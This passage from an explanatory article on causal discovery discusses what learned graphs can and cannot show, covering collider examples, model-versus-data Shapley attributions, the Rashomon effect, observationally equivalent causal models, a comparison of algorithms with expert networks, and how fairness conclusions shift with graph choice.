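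An edge in a CI graph can be checked by prediction on fresh data but not by intervention, because it does not imply that changing one variable changes the other. In the collider example C = A + B + noise, the edge between A and B is correct even though changing A does nothing to B. To check that edge, we can test whether B helps predict A when C is also known.

Even a well-run experiment can miss a real arrow if two effects cancel. For example, opening the window at random does not change the temperature of a room with a perfect thermostat, because the heating makes up for the lost heat. To see the window's effect, the experimenter also has to switch off the thermostat.

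## What can a learned graph explain?

Suppose a learned graph has an edge between a woman's weight and diabetes in pregnancy. A reader could take the edge as a dependence in the data, as a description of what some fitted model uses, as advice on which variables help with prediction, or as a claim that changing a woman's weight would change her risk. Each reading is true under different conditions, so a disagreement between two methods can matter under one reading but not another.

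| Reading of the graph | What has to be true | Disagreements that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of dependences in the data | The method made correct statistical decisions, and the reader knows what it conditioned on | Those that remain once both graphs are of the same type |
| Description of a fitted model | The model's output depends on exactly the inputs that the graph joins to it | Only those between a graph and its own model |
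| List of useful predictors | The neighbours of a variable predict it well in new rows | Those that change accuracy |
| Claim about causes | Changing one variable from outside changes the other | All of them, including the direction of each arrow |

In the collider example, A → C ← B, the CI graph's edge between A and B accurately summarizes the data and correctly shows that each variable helps predict the other given C, but it is wrong if read as a causal link.

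### True to the model or to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows how a description of the data can conflict with a description of a model. The paper uses Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction for one person among the variables. The calculation reveals the person's values one at a time, records how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages these changes over all possible orders. One version keeps the unrevealed values correlated with the revealed ones, while the other breaks those correlations.

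Researchers trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not BMI. The version of the attribution method that breaks correlations between variables gives BMI no credit, which is correct for the model. BMI gets some credit under the version that keeps those correlations, because it is correlated with variables the model uses, and this is correct for the data.

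Which version is more useful depends on the task. For loan applicants who wanted to lower their predicted risk of default, the version that breaks correlations was a much better guide, because changing a variable that the model ignores does not change the prediction.

The search for genes gave the opposite result. Chen and colleagues took real activity data for 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response from 40 of them, and fitted a lasso. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, some of which may also affect the response. Ranking genes by the version that keeps correlations recovered more of the 40.

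### The argument from equal prediction

If models built on different graphs predict equally well, we cannot use accuracy to choose between the graphs. The two neural graphical models of the birth records had similar accuracy, although their graphs differed on more edges than they shared. Shrivastava and Chajewska wrote that they were still running experiments on how much the choice of graph affects accuracy.

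The Rashomon effect, named by the statistician Leo Breiman, is the existence of many different but equally good models. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that, because of this effect, researchers cannot determine which model generated their data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) points out that noise and small samples allow many such models, and that an explanation of any one describes only one possibility.

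Liao, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Learning All Credible Bayesian Network Structures for Model Averaging*, modified the exact search program GOBNILP to collect and count every Bayesian network graph that scores close to the best one. One of their cut-offs was a Bayes factor of 20, meaning that the data are at most 20 times as probable under the best graph as under any other graph collected. With BIC, this means a score within about 3 units of the best.

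| Data | Variables | Rows | Near-best graphs | Equivalence classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 14 | 32,561 | 1,140 | 570 |
| Wine | 14 | 178 | 3,449 | 576 |
| Hepatitis | 20 | 155 | 87,169 | 15,358 |
| Wheat mildew model | 35 | 1,000 | 1,026 | 2 |

Graphs in the same class fit equally well by definition, so the last column matters more. Even with 32,561 rows, the near-best graphs for the census data implied 570 different sets of conditional independences. When Liao and colleagues used BDeu instead of BIC on the same data, they found 792 near-best graphs in only 19 classes.

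A short list of candidate graphs might not include the true one. With 1,000 rows, BIC's penalty makes the true mildew graph score far lower than even an empty graph, so the true graph cannot be in either of the two near-best classes.

Predictive accuracy rules out some graphs, such as those that omit a strong predictor with no substitute. It is much less useful for detecting surplus edges, interchangeable predictors or reversed arrows. The true model also does not always fit best. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) argues that a model of the process that generated the data can have a higher training error than one that relies on spurious correlations.

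### A faithful description of the wrong thing

Each learned graph describes its own model, even when other models produce different graphs. For example, a zero path score in a neural graphical model is a fact about that model. This matters to anyone who has to audit the model or predict how it will behave.

A graph can faithfully explain a reliable model without describing the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine this problem for machine learning models in general. Scientists check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither check uses any information about how the phenomenon itself works, so even a perfect model and a perfect explanation of it would not show that the explanation describes the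 phenomenon.

Oh and Jin accept that a reliable model gives scientists reason to believe its predictions, and that a faithful explanation can suggest how the phenomenon might work. But they accept the second claim only when the explanation has outside support, such as established theory, evidence from systems whose structure is known, or an experiment. Without that support, scientists cannot tell a real mechanism from a pattern that only helps with prediction.

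### One correlation, five explanations

Two variables are enough to show this gap. Let X and Y be Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.6. One model has the arrow X → Y, with Y = 0.6X + noise. The other has Y → X, with X = 0.6Y + noise. In both, the noise has variance 0.64. The two models imply the same joint distribution, so they have the same likelihood and BIC score and predict equally well.

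The graphs X → Y and Y → X predict different effects of interventions. If X → Y is right, raising X by one unit raises Y by 0.6 on average. If Y → X is right, raising X leaves Y unchanged, because X is only an effect of Y.

Unmeasured causes and the way rows enter the table add further possibilities:

| Explanation of the 0.6 correlation | Raise X by 1 | Raise Y by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | Y rises by 0.6 | X unchanged |
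| Y causes X | Y unchanged | X rises by 0.6 |
| A hidden variable causes both | Y unchanged | X unchanged |
| A hidden variable raises both, and X lowers Y | Y falls by 0.2 | X unchanged |
| Only rows with similar X and Y enter the table | Y unchanged | X unchanged |

In the fourth row, a hidden variable H has variance 1, X = 0.894H + noise, and Y = 0.894H − 0.2X + noise. H contributes 0.894 × 0.894 = 0.8 to the correlation, and the effect of X on Y subtracts 0.2. Similarly, patients in more pain may take higher doses of a painkiller, so dose and pain rise together even though the drug reduces pain.

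The last row covers selection. If people tend to marry someone of similar height, a table of married couples will show a correlation between the partners' heights, but making one partner taller would not change the other's height. The birth records are also a selected sample, because they cover only live births. Two conditions that both increase the risk of losing a pregnancy can be unrelated among all pregnancies but related among live births.

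Some algorithms allow for hidden causes and selection. One is FCI, a relative of PC, which marks each end of an edge separately. *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (Hahn, Zajak et al., 2026) explains the marks. On an edge between X and Y, an arrowhead at Y means that Y does not cause X, directly or indirectly, in any causal graph that fits the independences. A tail at Y means that Y causes X in all of these graphs, and a circle means that it does in some but not others. With only X and Y in the table, FCI puts a circle at both ends.

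Other variables can determine some of these marks, but only if the data are faithful to the true graph and the test results are correct. Hahn and colleagues warn that, as in PC, one missed dependence can introduce errors into the rest of the graph.

Collecting more rows of the same kind cannot show which of the five explanations is correct. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. If some combinations of values never occur without intervention, no amount of observational data can reduce the worst-case error in predicting interventions below a certain minimum.

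They also give an example with image classifiers, which they trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits whose ink colour was correlated with their size. The classifiers made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when they edited individual digits, the classifiers' answers differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time, as often as colour-based labels did.

Their remedy is to keep a list of candidate models, run an intervention on which the candidates disagree, and discard those that predicted the result wrongly. If the true model was on the original list, then once no feasible intervention separates the remaining candidates, they all predict the result of every feasible intervention correctly. The procedure took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. If every candidate shares a mistake, this guarantee can fail without warning. In one such case, 20 extra random interventions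 exposed 69% of the invalid guarantees.

### Fourteen algorithm variants and four expert networks

Researchers who cannot intervene often compare a learned graph with expert opinion. Constantinou, Fenton and Neil (2018) did this with 14 algorithm variants and four published networks in *How do some Bayesian Network machine learned graphs compare to causal knowledge?* Three had real data, which covered 386 patients discharged from secure psychiatric care, 953 released prisoners, and football teams (300 records). For the fourth, a model of the London housing market, the researchers generated data from the expert network itself.

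The table gives the range across the algorithms.

| Data | Arrows in expert graph | Found, same direction | Found, either direction | Extra arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 83 | 2–10 | 4–18 | 19–30 |
| Prisoners | 102 | 1–13 | 9–18 | 33–61 |
| Football | 22 | 0–5 | 5–6 | 6–9 |
| Housing, 1,000 simulated rows | 31 | 4–18 | 17–23 | 4–7 |

On the real data, no algorithm found even a third of the experts' arrows, even ignoring direction, while every algorithm found more than half on the simulated data. Some of the mismatch comes from how the graphs were compared. Before comparing them, the researchers removed variables that the experts had included but nobody had measured. If a removed variable caused two others, a learned edge between those two could reflect a real dependence and still count as an extra arrow.

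The expert graphs had by far the worst BIC scores on the real data. For football, the expert graph scored about −132,600, while the learned graphs scored between −5,200 and −7,600. The gap arose mainly because the expert graph needed far more parameters than 300 rows could support. Yet the expert graphs ranked in the top three by AUC for 12 of the 17 target variables, compared with 9 for the fast version of greedy equivalence search.

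That result is weaker than it sounds. The software offered no cross-validation, so the models were tested on the same rows used to fit their parameters, and a model with too many parameters can partly memorise those rows. On the housing data, where the expert graph was the true one, the expert graph reached the top three in 10 of 16 comparisons, while greedy equivalence search did so in 13. Constantinou and colleagues conclude that predictive accuracy is a poor measure of causality.

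Experts can be wrong too. The study tested whether the data deviated from a graph's predictions by more than chance would explain. When the researchers treated missing values as a separate category, all three expert graphs passed. When they assumed that values were missing at random, the graphs for patients and prisoners failed. But the same test rejected the true housing graph at every sample size, so neither result provides much evidence about whether the experts were right. If an expert and an algorithm disagree about a cause, at least one of them is wrong, and this study cannot show which.

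### A fairness test that depends on the graph

An error in a graph can affect later work that relies on it. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, used learned graphs to test common advice on making prediction models fairer. Earlier research had found that dropping variables such as education or working hours usually makes a model less fair, and they checked whether this still holds when the causal relationships behind the data change.

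They learned graphs with the algorithms PC, greedy equivalence search (GES) and SIMY. Where an algorithm left an edge undirected, they tried both directions. They then fitted each directed graph to the data, generated artificial datasets from it, and searched for two graphs that led to opposite conclusions.

On the Adult census data, one graph from GES had an arrow from gender to occupation. With that graph, dropping working hours and marital status added 0.15 to the gap between how often the model recognised high-income men and how often it recognised high-income women. Another graph from the same equivalence class had the arrow from occupation to gender, and with it, dropping variables narrowed the gap, whichever set was dropped. An analyst would therefore keep all the variables if given the first graph but drop some if given the second.

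The direction of the arrow may not cause this reversal. Equivalent graphs can produce exactly the same data if their distributions are flexible enough, so the differences must come from the formulas the researchers fitted, random variation in the weights, or the deliberate search for contrasts. For one variable-selection method, every contrasting pair in the main results was the same graph with different weights.

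The choice of algorithm matters because it determines which graphs the search can examine:

| Data | Directed graphs from PC | From GES | From SIMY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| Bank customers | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| Students | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Monjezi and colleagues do not report separate conclusions for each algorithm. But on the student data, some pairs of contrasting graphs differ in eight edges, and two graphs from an equivalence class of four graphs can differ in at most three, so those pairs probably came from different algorithms. For one of these pairs, keeping only the top tenth of the variables widened the gap by 0.02 under one graph and narrowed it by 0.03 under the other. The conclusion therefore probably changed with the algorithm, although both effects are tiny.

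### Edges as hypotheses

Many researchers who use learned graphs don't make strong causal claims about them. *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks* (2016) calls such networks "highly exploratory hypothesis-generating structures" that may indicate causal effects, but warns that colliders make it unsafe to treat the networks as the skeleton of a causal graph.

Defenders of CI graphs also point out that these graphs avoid the problem of equivalent models. *Estimating Psychological Networks and their Accuracy* (2016) notes that no two undirected networks imply the same independences. The graph is therefore a unique summary of dependences, but it does not identify their causes, since all five explanations of the 0.6 correlation give the same undirected edge. *Generalized Network Psychometrics* (2016) adds that data from a network of variables that affect one another can also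 fit a model with a hidden common cause.

Epskamp and colleagues describe a range of ways to interpret an undirected network. In the weakest interpretation, the network only shows which variables predict one another. In the strongest, it is a model of how the data arose, and each edge is a symmetric effect, as in some models in physics. The strongest interpretation needs evidence that the influence runs both ways, which a table of correlations cannot provide.

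Oh and Jin's objection applies to inferring a mechanism directly from a learned edge. Edges can still help researchers decide what to test next, even if most of them are wrong. In the *E. coli* example, 6.8% of the learned edges matched known interactions, compared with 3.3% of all possible pairs. A biologist would need to test about 15 learned edges to find one known interaction, compared with about 30 pairs chosen at random.
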